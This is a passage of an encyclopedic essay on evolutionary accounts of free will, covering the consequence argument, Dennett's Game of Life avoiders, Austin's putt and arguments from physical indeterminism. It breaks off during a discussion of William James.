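# Free will as an evolved capacity for prediction and control

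## What the evolutionary account of free will claims

Free will is, roughly, the capacity to choose between courses of action and to control what one does. Philosophers have long argued over whether anyone can have this capacity in a world that runs on physical laws. Since the 1980s, some philosophers, and more recently some biologists, have argued that free will evolved. On their account, natural selection gradually made organisms better at predicting and controlling what happened around them, and human free will is a late and elaborate form of that ability.

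When a stone comes loose from a cliff above a basking lizard, the stone's path depends on gravity, the air and whatever it hits on the way down. If a gust pushes it left, it lands further left, because nothing in the stone corrects for the push. The lizard obeys the same physics, but where it goes also depends on where the stone is going to be. Light from the stone reaches the lizard's eye, and the lizard runs before anything has touched it, swerving if the stone bounces.

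Prediction, in this sense, means using present or past information to anticipate a future state. It does not require awareness, so the lizard need not think about stones. Control means bringing a variable to a preferred state and holding it there despite a range of disturbances. Here the variable is the distance between the lizard and the stone's path, and the disturbances are the bounces and gusts. The lizard, unlike the stone, is an agent, meaning a system that uses information about its surroundings to act toward goals.

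The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, describes agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the situation at hand, and monitor how the action is going. Spinuzzi (2023), in notes on Tomasello's book, lists three parts: a goal or reference value, a sensing device, and a device that compares the goal with what is sensed and produces a decision. Even a thermostat has crude versions of all three, so an account of free will must add a good deal to feedback control.

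### Four claims

The account comes to four claims. It pays to keep them apart, because evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

1. Prediction and control come in degrees.
2. Natural selection favoured more of them, at least in some lineages.
3. No physical law changed while this happened.
4. Their developed form is what the words "free will" name, or at any rate the part of free will worth wanting.

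There is wide agreement that free will comes in degrees. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, holds that a scientific concept of free will cannot be qualitative. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, allows that judgements of free will may come in degrees, since agents differ in how rich their goals, options and control are. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, also calls free will "graded", but proposes that it requires six capacities together. On that view, a creature that wholly lacked one of the six would not have free will, however well it did on the other five. Verschure also warns against reading too much into the continuity between simple and complex organisms. A single cell maintains a boundary against its surroundings, but it does not simulate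 the future or infer what others intend.

Tomasello, Brembs and Verschure name different selection pressures. Tomasello starts from the unpredictability of the world, since no organism can come prepared for every situation it might meet. Brembs stresses enemies that exploit predictable behaviour. A fish that senses a sudden pressure change on one side bends into a C shape and darts the other way, which usually takes it away from danger. The tentacled snake triggers this reflex with a rear part of its body, so that the fish darts into its mouth. For Verschure, the major change came with the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago, when animals began having to deal with other agents, at first as predators and prey and later as companions with hidden intentions. Brembs treats flexibility as a trade-off, because variable behaviour is less efficient and is an advantage only where predictability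 is dangerous or the environment may change.

The most disputed claim is that this capacity deserves the name "free will". Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who did most to start this line of thought, spoke of the "varieties of free will worth wanting". List follows him in not requiring that a free choice escape the laws of nature or that the agent control everything that shaped her character. A judge requires neither when distinguishing a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. Critics answer that this changes the subject. William James called the attempt to reconcile freedom with determinism a "quagmire of evasion", and Verschure brings the same charge against Dennett. Tomasello mostly avoids the dispute by writing about agency, a word that, as emptywheel's *free will agency and evolution* (2023) remarks, carries less moral baggage.

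Whether to call this capacity free will matters because most philosophers think moral responsibility requires free will. A sceptic can accept that prediction and control come in degrees, that natural selection favoured them and that the laws of physics did not change as they evolved, and still deny that anybody has free will.

### The consequence argument

The claim that no law changed raises the question of determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Compatibilists think free will can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians are incompatibilists who think that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. List cites a recent survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

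The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) explains that determinism is a thesis about what the laws fix, not about what any finite creature could work out. A lizard may predict badly in a deterministic world and very well in a world with some chance in it. Determinism also differs from fatalism, the idea that things will turn out the same whatever anyone does. In a deterministic world, the lizard survives because it ran, and the stone would have hit it if it had stayed put.

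Peter van Inwagen gave the standard argument that determinism threatens free will in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

He also gave a formal version. Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before any agents existed, L all the laws of nature, and P any truth, for instance that a certain driver braked. "□" means "it is logically necessary that", "→" means "if … then", and "Np" means "p is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". The argument uses two rules. Alpha is the rule that nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary. Beta is the rule that Nq follows from Np and N(p → q).

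1. □((H and L) → P). This is determinism.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → P)). From step 2, by Alpha.
4. NH. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). From steps 3 and 4, by Beta.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP. From steps 5 and 6, by Beta: nobody had a choice about whether the driver braked.

The argument depends mainly on Beta, which is invalid as it stands. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed this in 1996 with the example of a fair coin that nobody tossed but somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. Beta then implies that nobody had a choice about its landing neither way, but somebody did, because they could have tossed it. Van Inwagen conceded the point and replaced N with a stronger operator: p is true, and nobody could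 ever have done anything such that p might then have been false. The counterexample no longer works, because a tossed coin might have landed heads. The past and the laws still seem to meet the stricter condition, so the repaired argument is about as worrying as the original.

Evolution does not obviously help with any of this. H describes the world before there were agents, so if determinism is true, H and L fix the whole history of natural selection and everything that animals and people do. An organism that predicts better would then just be a more intricate consequence of H and L. A defender of the account has to do more than point to evolved abilities. She can deny determinism, or she can argue that "able to do otherwise" means something compatible with determinism.

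Denying determinism raises its own problem, known as the luck objection, which holds that agents do not control a choice settled by chance or by a character they did not choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the case of chance with a roulette wheel spinning inside the brain. If the wheel determines the act, the agent seems no freer than under determinism.

### Why nobody wants the laws to bend

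In his argument, van Inwagen assumes that the laws of nature limit what people can do, an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as relatively uncontroversial. The evolutionary writers accept it too. In *Can evolution explain free will?*, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell (2023) says that the organisation of a living thing constrains its parts without violating or overriding physics. Brembs rejects the idea of a non-physical mind because it lacks empirical support. Dennett, in a passage that List quotes, describes a person as nothing but roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism.

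Traditional libertarians such as Roderick Chisholm held that agents are uncaused causes of their acts, and they seem committed to a world at least partly without laws. Anyone who thinks free will evolved cannot accept this view, because natural selection works on differences in how organisms are built. It could not select for a power that did not depend on how an organism is built.

Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about what the constraint implies. Suppose a man kept his hand down during a vote although he was able to raise it. Under determinism, if he had raised it, either the remote past or the laws would have been different. David Lewis argued in 1981 that compatibilists do not thereby credit the man with power over the laws. They have to say only that he could have done something such that, had he done it, a law or the past would have been different, and not that his act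 would have *caused* the difference, which would be absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lewis successfully blocks the attempt to reduce compatibilism to absurdity, but incompatibilists still have a point because even this modest ability is hard to believe in. That assessment seems fair, since the incompatibilist argument does not refute compatibilism but does show that compatibilists need to explain what abilities are.

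### From Dennett to Verschure

Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) defended a kind of freedom that is compatible with determinism. It also argued that an act can be free without alternatives. Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other", yet people still consider his stand free. *Freedom Evolves* (2003) added the biology. Dennett told Publishers Weekly that people are "terribly afraid of determinism" and that he wanted to show them evolution was a friend. He also argued, as few others do, that if freedom evolved, it could go extinct. His reply to the consequence argument relies on "evitability", the opposite of inevitability. An outcome is evitable for an agent that can foresee it and act to avoid it. Dennett remained a compatibilist. He thought random or pseudo-random variation could help generate options, but a deterministic procedure can produce pseudo-random numbers, so his view does not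 require real chance.

Brembs's 2010 paper moved the discussion to flies, snails and worms. He rejects determinism, citing quantum physics, and places free will between chance and necessity, with brains adding variability to behaviour and controlling how much. He does not consider pure quantum chance to be freedom. He also concedes that it does not matter whether the tiny disturbances that a brain amplifies are quantum events or thermal noise. Thermal noise could exist in a deterministic world too, so his biological account seems to depend less on real chance than his philosophical position does.

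List's *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019) defines free will by three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and causal control over one's actions. Unlike Dennett in 1984, List insists on alternative possibilities, but he locates them at the level at which people describe one another as agents. He thinks they can exist at that level even if the underlying physics is deterministic. Tomasello's 2022 book sets out a sequence of four types of agency, from early vertebrates to early humans. Neither feedback control nor his typology depends on whether determinism is true.

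The account in Mitchell's *Free Agents* (2023) depends on chance. In a fully determined universe, he writes, there would be no doings, "merely inevitable happenings". He thinks physics leaves the future open, so low-level details do not fully determine what happens, and the organisation of a living thing can help determine the rest. This makes him a libertarian by the usual definition, though he does not appeal to uncaused causes. Verschure places him near the philosophers who trace free acts to indeterministic events in the brain.

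Verschure himself rules out randomness as a source of freedom. In his model, the agent generates alternatives deterministically from its own learning history. He does not call this compatibilism, because he thinks a causal theory of agency dissolves the conflict between free will and determinism. He says the consequence argument is "not defeated but reframed", since the agent's history, and not its microphysics, makes the difference to an act. This will not persuade an incompatibilist, because the learning history also follows from the past (H) and the laws of nature (L), which nobody chose.

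### What evidence could settle

Biology alone will not decide between these versions, since they all come with much the same evolutionary story. Other parts of the account are easier to test. Experiments on individual animals can show that a capacity exists, for example that a fly varies its turns when nothing around it varies, but not that selection produced it. That requires evidence of the capacity's benefit and its evolutionary history. Mathematical models and simulations can show that selection *could* have favoured the capacity, by working out what an organism gains from predicting and when the gain outweighs the drawbacks. Comparisons between species can then show whether the capacity occurs where the models predict it would be beneficial, although related species may share a trait simply because they inherited it.

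Whether the capacity deserves the name "free will" depends mostly on arguments, above all on whether some reply to the consequence argument works. Studying flies cannot settle the question. Thought experiments and surveys provide some evidence about what the words ordinarily mean, because they show when people call an act free or blame someone for it. However, ordinary use may itself be confused.

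Whether a machine counts as having free will depends largely on the criterion used. List asks whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an agent with goals, options and control, and he finds free will in AI less far-fetched than most people expect. Verschure requires all six of his capacities, including drives that arise from the system's own need to sustain itself, and judges that present AI systems lack them. Tests can establish whether a machine plans ahead or keeps to a goal when disturbed, but a machine that did both could still meet List's criterion without meeting Verschure's.

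## The argument from simple deterministic worlds

Dennett's best-known attempt to separate determinism from inevitability is in the second chapter of *Freedom Evolves*, where he takes an indisputably deterministic toy universe and tries to show that things in it can still avoid harm. If he is right, determinism alone does not make everything inevitable, and the evolution of better avoiders can count as the evolution of freedom. Anthony Campbell (2003), in a review also titled *Freedom Evolves*, says that readers who reject this step will not agree with the rest of the book.

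### Conway's Game of Life

The toy universe is the Game of Life, an invention of the British mathematician John Horton Conway. It is a grid of square cells, each either ON or OFF, and time passes in steps, or generations. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. What a cell does next depends only on how many of them are ON:

- If exactly two are ON, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are ON, the cell is ON in the next generation.
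- In all other cases it is OFF in the next generation.

This rule is the whole physics of the Life world. It determines every later grid from the starting grid. Earlier grids can't be worked out in the same way, because several different grids can lead to the same two-by-two square of ON cells.

Here is what happens to one group of five ON cells (#) over four generations:

```
start      1          2          3          4
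. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The top # in the starting grid has only one ON neighbour, so it goes OFF. The leftmost cell of the second row has three, so it comes ON. After four generations the original shape reappears one cell further down and one further right. Players call this shape a glider, and on an empty grid it repeats this movement forever. The cells stay in place and only switch on and off, and the glider is the shape that persists as they do.

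### From cells to avoiders

Anyone could work out a grid's future by applying the rule cell by cell, without mentioning gliders. But if nothing is in a glider's way, it will be 100 cells further down and 100 further to the right in 400 generations.

Some persisting patterns affect others. *Freedom Evolves*, book excerptise's page of annotated extracts from the book, reproduces William Poundstone's description of an "eater" meeting a glider. A bridge of ON cells forms between them and then dies of overpopulation, removing part of both. The eater repairs itself, but the glider does not, and the whole process takes four generations. The rule does not include eating or repair, but the words still mark a real difference, because the eater survives the collision and the glider does not.

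When people build things out of these patterns, the description changes again, because the parts now have purposes. In *Determinism and Inevitability*, the philosopher Helen Steward (2006) explains why the enthusiasts Dennett calls "Life hackers" have to think in terms of purposes. A grid of a million by a million cells has two to the trillionth power possible starting states, so trial and error is hopeless. Hackers instead consider which part will stop a stray glider from hitting the debris of an earlier reaction, and whether there is room for an eater. They want their creations to last, so they have good reason to include parts that can eat, deflect or dodge whatever might wreck those creations.

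Some patterns work as logic gates, and enough logic gates make a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Patterns can also move. One named Gemini does so by building a copy of itself over 34 million generations and destroying the original. Nothing in Conway's rule prevents a pattern from having a sensor, a program and a means of moving. Such a pattern could detect a glider, compute its path and move out of its way. If it moved the way Gemini does, it would have to detect the glider long before it arrived, because a glider travels 8.5 million cells in 34 million generations.

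Such a pattern would have a designer, so it is not evidence that avoidance evolves. The Life world is meant to show only that avoidance is compatible with determinism. According to Dennett, natural selection produced avoidance in our world. Reason's *Freedom Evolves*, a magazine review, traces his account from bacteria that swim away from toxic chemicals to birds that see and hear distant dangers.

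### The same machine, with and without a glider

Suppose a hacker builds a machine of this kind, much faster than Gemini, with a sensor some distance from its body. The machine is imaginary and the numbers are round, but everything follows Conway's rule.

In the first run the machine is alone on the grid. Its sensor registers nothing, and after 1,000 generations the machine is where it started.

For the second run, the hacker sets up an identical machine and adds a glider 100 cells away on the diagonal, heading for the machine's middle. The glider moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so it is due at generation 400. At generation 200 it passes the sensor, which sends a signal inwards. The signal can outrun the glider because influences in the Life world can travel up to one cell per generation. The machine shifts thirty cells to one side, and at generation 400 the glider crosses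 empty cells.

In a third run the glider is there again, but the hacker has removed the sensor. The machine stays put and the glider wrecks it.

All three runs used the same rule. The machine moved because the glider was present, and the sensor determined whether the machine survived. If the hacker aims the glider along another diagonal, the machine shifts in a different direction. This is control in the sense defined earlier.

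But the run with the dodge is as determined as the others. If the hacker restarts it from the same grid a thousand times, the machine dodges a thousand times. So what exactly was not inevitable? Dennett's argument, as Steward sets it out, goes like this:

1. In some deterministic worlds there are avoiders avoiding harms.
2. So in some deterministic worlds there are things that avoiders avoid.
3. Whatever an avoider avoids is avoidable, or "evitable".
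4. So in some deterministic worlds not everything is inevitable.
5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Dennett gives the obvious objection to an imaginary opponent, Conrad, who says that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen, and that nobody ever does this in a determined world. Dennett replies with the example of a baseball that you see coming at your face and dodge. He says it wasn't really going to hit you, because the ball itself set off the system that made you dodge. Similarly, the glider was going to hit the machine only if one leaves the machine's response out of the calculation. This seems right, and it is why determinism differs from fatalism.

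Steward finds a different gap in the argument. When incompatibilists say that everything is inevitable under determinism, they mean everything that *happens*. They can agree that the collision was avoidable, because it did not happen. But the five steps do not show that the dodge, which did happen, could have failed to happen.

Steward adds two premises to support Dennett's argument. The first is that whatever is avoidable could have come about. The second is that if an avoided outcome could have come about, what happened instead was not inevitable. The conclusion then follows, provided that the collision really *could* have come about in a determined world.

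### Austin's putt and two chess programs

Dennett worked out his account of "could" with Christopher Taylor. *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Taylor and Dennett 2010), a revision of a 2002 chapter, starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways for things to go. In its simplest model, a world is a function that assigns 1 to every place and time where there is matter and 0 to all others, much as a run of Life assigns ON or OFF to every cell in every generation. Something could have happened if it happens in at least one world within some set X, and the hard part is deciding which worlds belong in X.

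Their test case comes from a footnote by the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which he misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. Austin insists that he means he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it if things had been different.

On the narrow reading, X contains only worlds that have our laws and match ours exactly at some moment just before the putt. If determinism is true, our own world is the only one like this, and the golfer misses in it, so he could not have sunk the putt. On the broad reading, X also contains worlds that differ slightly, say in the breeze or the set of his shoulders. If he sinks the putt in some of those, he could have sunk it. But X must not be too broad. A bad golfer sinks the putt in worlds where he has had years of lessons, but nobody would conclude that he could have sunk it today.

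Austin himself gives Taylor and Dennett a reason to prefer the broad reading when he says that further experiments may confirm that he could have holed the putt. Any further putt will take place in slightly different conditions, so on the narrow reading it could not confirm anything about the one he missed. The narrow reading also implies that nothing has an ability it is not using. A steamship doing 20 knots would be unable to do 25, and a report of its abilities would be of little use to the captain.

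Taylor and Dennett's other example is a pair of chess programs, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), a blog post on the chapter, outlines. The programs follow fixed algorithms but use pseudo-random numbers, so they can play many different games, which together show what each program is able to do. In a passage that Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes, Taylor and Dennett stress that the play is still determined, since the same "random" digits come out each time the computer restarts.

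Suppose one of the programs misses a winning sacrifice. To find out whether it could have found the move, a programmer would look at how it plays in similar positions, because replaying the game from the same restart would only produce the same mistake. If the program usually finds such sacrifices, this miss was a slip, but if it never does, she has found a limit of the program that she needs to fix.

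The same reasoning applies to the machine in the Life world. If the glider starts on a slightly different line, or the signal is delayed a little, the machine gets hit in some of the resulting grids, so in the broad sense the collision could have happened.

Steward objects that "inevitable" must now have two readings as well. An outcome is inevitable, roughly, if nothing else could have happened, so the dodge was inevitable on the narrow reading of "could" but not on the broad one. Determinism implies narrow inevitability more or less by definition. Dennett tries to exclude the narrow sense by appeal to etymology. He argues that "inevitable" means unavoidable, so one has to ask "by whom?", and the universe is not an agent with an interest in avoiding anything. But Steward points out that "impossible" comes from a verb for being able, and people use it of things that have nothing to do with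 anyone's abilities. She is right, so Dennett has established only the qualified conclusion that determinism does not imply inevitability in the broad sense.

Steward also doubts that "could have" is a claim about other worlds. Suppose a duck quacked just as Austin putted. By looking at worlds without the quack, we may learn that he *would* have holed the putt, or that he *might* have. But a complete beginner might have holed it too, by luck. In the sense that matters for freedom, saying that Austin "could have" holed it means that he had the ability to, and he had it in the actual world, because he was a good golfer, on form, with a short putt and light winds. Steward thinks such everyday claims are plainly true and inconsistent with determinism, which allows only one possible future. The claim of inconsistency seems less convincing, since a deterministic world can contain skill, form and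 light winds. If "could" mainly describes an ability, compatibilists may be able to reconcile it with determinism without looking at other worlds.

### Which step of the consequence argument the reply attacks

In their reply to the consequence argument, Taylor and Dennett attack its inference rather than its premise that the past and the laws are not up to us. Instead of van Inwagen's rule Beta, they use the principle that if someone has the power to cause one thing, and it cannot happen without a second, then that person also has the power to cause the second. On this version of the argument, if determinism is true, Austin could not have holed the putt without the remote past or the laws being different. So if he had the power to hole it, he had the power to make the past or the laws different, which is absurd.

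The principle is mistaken, because nobody can switch on a lamp without two and two making four, yet that gives no one power over arithmetic. Taylor and Dennett explain the mistake by defining the power to cause an outcome. A person has this power if there is a close world where she acts in a certain way and the outcome occurs, and if in all worlds similar to that one it occurs *only* if she acts that way. Austin has this power over the putt, assuming that in nearby worlds the ball drops only if he hits it straight. He does not have it over the past, because in many nearby worlds some detail of the remote past is different and he still hits the ball crooked.

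The definition rests on the view that people who ask what caused an event mostly want to know what it depended on. If determinism is true, the state of the universe just after the big bang was *sufficient* for the assassination of John F. Kennedy. It was not *necessary*, since Kennedy could have been shot even if some atom had started out elsewhere, so a complete description of that state does not show what his death depended on. The hacker who removes the sensor and watches the glider hit the machine learns what the machine's survival depended on.

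The definition disposes of the principle about powers, but the consequence argument can do without it. Johan Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, points out that contemporary incompatibilists rely on a weaker rule. If Austin can do something such that one statement would be true, and that statement entails another, then he can do something such that the other would be true. (He can switch on a lamp, and if he did, two and two would make four. This is harmless, because the rule does not credit him with *making* it so.) With this rule and a similar one for step 5, the argument runs as follows:

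1. Given determinism, the remote past and the laws together entail that Austin misses.
2. Suppose he can do something such that he would not miss.
3. Then he can do something such that either the past or the laws would be different.
4. Nobody can do anything such that the remote past might be different.
5. So he can do something such that the laws would be different.
6. Nobody can do that either, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

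All of this is consistent with what Taylor and Dennett say about powers. A compatibilist who accepts the rules has to reject step 4 or step 6. Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, reports that Taylor defended rejecting step 4 in correspondence, arguing that if one had acted otherwise, the past would have been different, at least shortly before the act. Gustafsson finds this fairly convincing but denies that it makes anyone *able* to act so that the past would have been different. Taylor and Dennett also wrote a rebuttal of his 2020 paper. They say in *Lovers of the Consequence argument*, a notice on Dennett's website, that the journal *Analysis* would not consider the rebuttal because there was no reasonable way to anonymise the authors. *A timid response to the consequence argument* (2023) examines the inference itself and argues that the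 examples in its favour fail to establish it unless they beg the question.

Rejecting step 4 fits the broad reading better than attacking the argument's logic does. If determinism is true, any world with our laws in which Austin holes his putt has a past that differs slightly from ours at every earlier time. So anyone who takes such worlds to show what he could have done is already allowing the past to differ.

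Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* gives a separate reply that draws more on evolution. It compares free choice to mammals, which evolved gradually. An argument that ignores this seems to show that there have never been any mammals, since every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and even one mammal would need an infinite line of mammal mothers, but there have been only finitely many mammals. Dennett argues that, similarly, my present choice is up to me even though the distant past was not. It is up to me because some of the recent choices that led to it were up to me, and the same is true of those choices for some way back, but not forever.

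Gustafsson answers that the consequence argument contains no such chain. The remote past and the laws entail today's act directly, without intermediate steps over which "up to me" could gradually begin to apply. He suggests that the mammal example might work better against Galen Strawson, who argues that to be responsible for a choice one must be responsible for its causes, for their causes, and so on without end. That argument has the form of a regress, so an appeal to gradual beginnings is a more suitable reply to it.

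### Avoiding harm and being able to do otherwise

Dennett thinks defenders of the narrow reading bear the burden of proof. He says that serious investigators of what is possible never ask whether the same event would recur in exactly the same circumstances, and he sees no reason why anyone should be interested in that. John Martin Fischer (2003), reviewing the book in *The Journal of Philosophy*, offers a reason. He argues that scientists use broad notions of possibility partly because they do not know every detail of the past, but someone who thinks two courses of action are open to her pictures both as continuing the one actual past. The benefits along a path give her a reason to take it only if she can "get there from here", and a path in a world with a slightly different past does not start from her actual situation.

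A compatibilist could answer that the person deliberating, like the scientist, does not know which path the past and the laws lead to, and so has to treat both as open. But this explains only why both paths *seem* open. Fischer himself thinks that moral responsibility requires sensitivity to reasons and is compatible with determinism. He objects that Dennett dismisses as uninteresting a kind of freedom that people have cared about for thousands of years.

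The biologist Jerry Coyne objects more bluntly in *Did freedom evolve?* (2010), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Discussing the baseball example, he says that evolved eyes detect the ball and evolved neurons turn the head, but that this is all physics, so nobody really chose to turn. He calls the argument a shell game because it replaces free will as most people conceive of it, in which one could have made more than one choice, with something else.

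Part of this is easy to answer, because a choice can consist of molecules, just as a game of chess can consist of events in a circuit. Dodging a ball is also a poor example of choice on anyone's view, because it is close to a reflex. Dennett distinguishes "situation-action machines", which have a fixed response to each kind of situation, from "choice machines", which work out which of several responses would turn out best. He puts amoebas and birds in the first group and people in the second. But a choice machine in a deterministic world still does the only thing that the past and the laws of nature allow, so it does not have free will as Coyne conceives it.

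Logos' *Daniel Dennett's Choice*, another review, calls the procedure "bait and switch". The reviewer objects that if freedom is just the capacity to achieve what is of value in a range of circumstances, then thermostats have it, though they do not "own" the values they seek. Dennett can reply that freedom comes in degrees and that a choice machine has far more of it than a thermostat. The charge of bait and switch is harder for him to answer, because the reviewer wanted something other than more control. Dennett more or less admits this when he writes that tradition gives free will properties that his variety lacks, and "so much the worse for tradition".

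The same review presents Dennett as arguing that avoidance requires determinism, because nobody can avoid what they cannot predict, and only regular causes make things predictable. This claim is too strong, since prediction can also work well in a world with some chance.

The critics think Dennett's account lacks what George Graham calls a "two-way power". In his review, also titled *Freedom Evolves*, Graham imagines deciding between writing the review and having a beer with a friend while watching basketball. Having free will, in his sense, means being able to do either as one is, here and now, and not merely if one's desires had been different. Dennett denies that anyone has this power or should want it.

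The Game of Life shows that agents in a determined world can avoid harms, and that some can be much better at it than others, but it does not show that they could have done otherwise in Graham's sense. The broad reading adds a weaker sense in which they could have. This sense is respectable, since golfers and engineers rely on it all the time. It may even be enough for praise and blame, though facts about gliders could not establish that. Some sympathisers accept a weaker claim, including the philosopher Julian Baggini. Why Evolution Is True's *Julian Baggini on free will* (2022) quotes a passage in which he also uses Austin's putt. He grants that in one sense it is never literally true that we could have done otherwise, but he still finds the thought useful.

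### Laws that never change

Danko Georgiev (2021), in *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will*, objects that free will could not have evolved in a deterministic world. He reasons that the laws of physics do not change over time, so if they rule out free will for us, they also ruled it out for the first bacteria, and natural selection could not have introduced it gradually.

Georgiev defines free will as the capacity to choose among at least two futures that are physically possible, and he proposes a way to measure it. If the laws give the options probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the amount of free will in a choice, in bits, is

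F = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Someone equally likely to pick vanilla or chocolate ice cream exercises one bit of free will. If the odds are 75% to 25%, the figure drops to about 0.8 bits, and for someone certain to pick vanilla it is zero. In a deterministic world, one future always has probability 1, so the figure is zero for every agent. This is true even if the world is chaotic, because a chaotic system is hard to predict but still has only one future.

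The sums are right, but the fact that the laws never change does not support the conclusion. The laws that permit flight were the same before anything had wings. Conway's rule is the same whether or not a grid contains an avoider, but only an avoider can dodge a glider. In Georgiev's own theory, quantum laws do not evolve either, yet he thinks natural selection could adjust how much free will animals exercise under them. His objection therefore rests on the claim that determinism forbids free will, which he has built into his definition. Someone who defines free will as a capacity to foresee harms and avoid them can reply that deterministic laws never forbade it.

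The measure also gives strange results. It is highest when a person does not care which of two ice creams she gets. It is zero for someone who is certain to pull a child out of a pond because she sees every reason to do so and none against. It is also zero for Luther, if he really could do no other. In a deterministic world, the falling stone and the lizard that dodges it both score zero.

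## Arguments from chance and from levels of description

George Graham wanted free will to include the power to do either of two things given one's present state and circumstances. Nothing in the Game of Life has that power. Two other proposals try to supply it without changing the laws of physics. Kevin Mitchell thinks physics leaves some outcomes open, and looks for the power there. Christian List looks for it at a higher level of description, where people explain actions by beliefs and desires.

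### How physics might leave the future open

Few philosophers now believe that the universe is strictly deterministic, yet most of the debate about free will still starts from that assumption. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) reject this starting point and argue against determinism at two scales.

At the scale of particles, they rely on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle from quantum mechanics, which says that the more exact a particle's position is, the less exact its momentum is. They take this as a fact about the particle, not about the instruments that measure it. Their evidence is that matter keeps some energy even at absolute zero. If its particles stopped completely, each would have an exact position and an exact momentum at once, which the principle forbids. So the world is never in a completely definite state for the laws of physics to act on.

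Many philosophers accept that some events among particles are random but still treat brains as deterministic, because the randomness might average out in anything as large as a neuron. Potter and colleagues answer with an argument by the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin. Even in classical physics, the state of a system fixes its future only if every position and speed has an exact value, with infinitely many decimal places. Nearly all such numbers contain infinite information, but a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount. So the digits past some decimal place have no definite value.

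The missing digits hardly matter for a planet's orbit over the next few centuries, but they do matter in a chaotic system, where small differences grow quickly. A difference that doubles every second becomes a billion times larger in about thirty seconds. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in the 1960s, when he restarted a simulated weather system from numbers with fewer decimal places and eventually got completely different weather. In simulations of three black holes, the outcome can depend on differences smaller than the Planck length, which Potter and colleagues describe as the smallest possible subdivision of space. They argue that brains are chaotic too, and that the present state of a brain therefore leaves several futures open. Mitchell's book *Free Agents*, as quoted in Reason's *Did Evolution Give Us Free Will?*, describes the present as "the time during which this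 indefiniteness becomes definite".

If this is right, the first step of the consequence argument is false, because the past and the laws do not entail what anyone does today. But the premise is less secure than Potter and colleagues suggest. Reason calls Del Santo and Gisin's challenge "controversial", and a determinist can reply that a position is not information that space has to store. Quantum mechanics also has a deterministic interpretation, Bohmian mechanics. Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, point out that no simple experiment could settle the matter, because anyone who looks back finds only the one possibility that came about. Present physics makes an open future a reasonable assumption but does not establish it.

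### From an open future to an agent

On this account the weather also has an open future, so an open future is not enough to make something free. Potter and colleagues therefore want philosophers to ask where control comes from instead of where freedom comes from. That means explaining how an agent gets the outcome she wanted and prevents all the others that were physically possible.

Mitchell's answer starts with single cells. A bacterium picks up several chemical signals at once, combines them with its present state and recent history, and responds as a whole. A molecule that binds to a receptor counts as a sign of food or danger, so Mitchell says it gives the organism a "reason" to approach or retreat.

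Nervous systems take this much further. A neuron fires when its inputs are strong enough, and many different arrangements of molecules can produce the same firing. Other neurons respond to patterns of firing, and these patterns stand for things, such as a hawk overhead. A rabbit runs from the hawk whichever molecules carried the signal, but it would stay put if the pattern stood for a pigeon. In this sense, Mitchell holds, the meaning of a signal determines what an animal does, rather than the microscopic detail. Higher levels also influence lower ones, because an animal's goals change how its lower-level circuits process input. For example, a rabbit heading for its burrow passes clover that it would have stopped to eat a minute earlier.

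Selection can explain why the meanings are mostly right, because bacteria that swam towards poison left few descendants. It can also explain why animals came to look further ahead. Princeton University Press's summary of *Free Agents* traces this development from the first nervous systems, which gave animals a way to learn, to the ability to model, predict and simulate, which reached its peak in human imagination.

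All of this could happen in a deterministic world. Dennett once described a robot explorer designed to resist random disturbances, and the signals inside such a robot could also have meanings. Mitchell needs chance for a different reason. He thinks that in a deterministic world the particles already determine everything that happens, which leaves nothing for the animal's organisation to determine.

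### Chance first, then choice

Mitchell also argues that noise is useful in decisions because random brain activity helps generate options, which the animal then selects among based on its reasons. Verschure links this two-stage pattern to Darwin and William James. In natural selection, mutations likewise arise without regard to their usefulness, and the environment then filters them.

James made the comparison in 1880, when he described new ideas as random products of an unstable brain, which the outside world then keeps or rejects. Four years later, in a lecture called *The Dilemma of Determinism*, he gave an example in which chance persists right up to the choice. He imagined walking home down Divinity Avenue, then having some power erase those ten minutes and put him back at the door of the lecture hall exactly as he was. This time he goes down Oxford Street. James challenged determinists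 to say, just from looking at the two walks, which one had been impossible.

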